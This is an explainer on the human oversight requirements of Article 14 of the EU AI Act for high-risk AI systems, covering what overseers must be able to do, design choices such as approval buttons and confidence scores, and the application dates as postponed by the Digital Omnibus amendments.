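Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk. Acting on its own isn't enough to make an agent high-risk, so a coding assistant normally wouldn't qualify.

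Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system safely. Under a separate article, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

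The Act doesn't prescribe a confidence format or a target override rate. An "approve or reject" button gives people the power to override, but a provider whose users approve dangerous actions by reflex may struggle to show that the oversight is effective. A confidence percentage could help people interpret the output, but a badly calibrated one could make automation bias worse.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The 2026 amendments, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.
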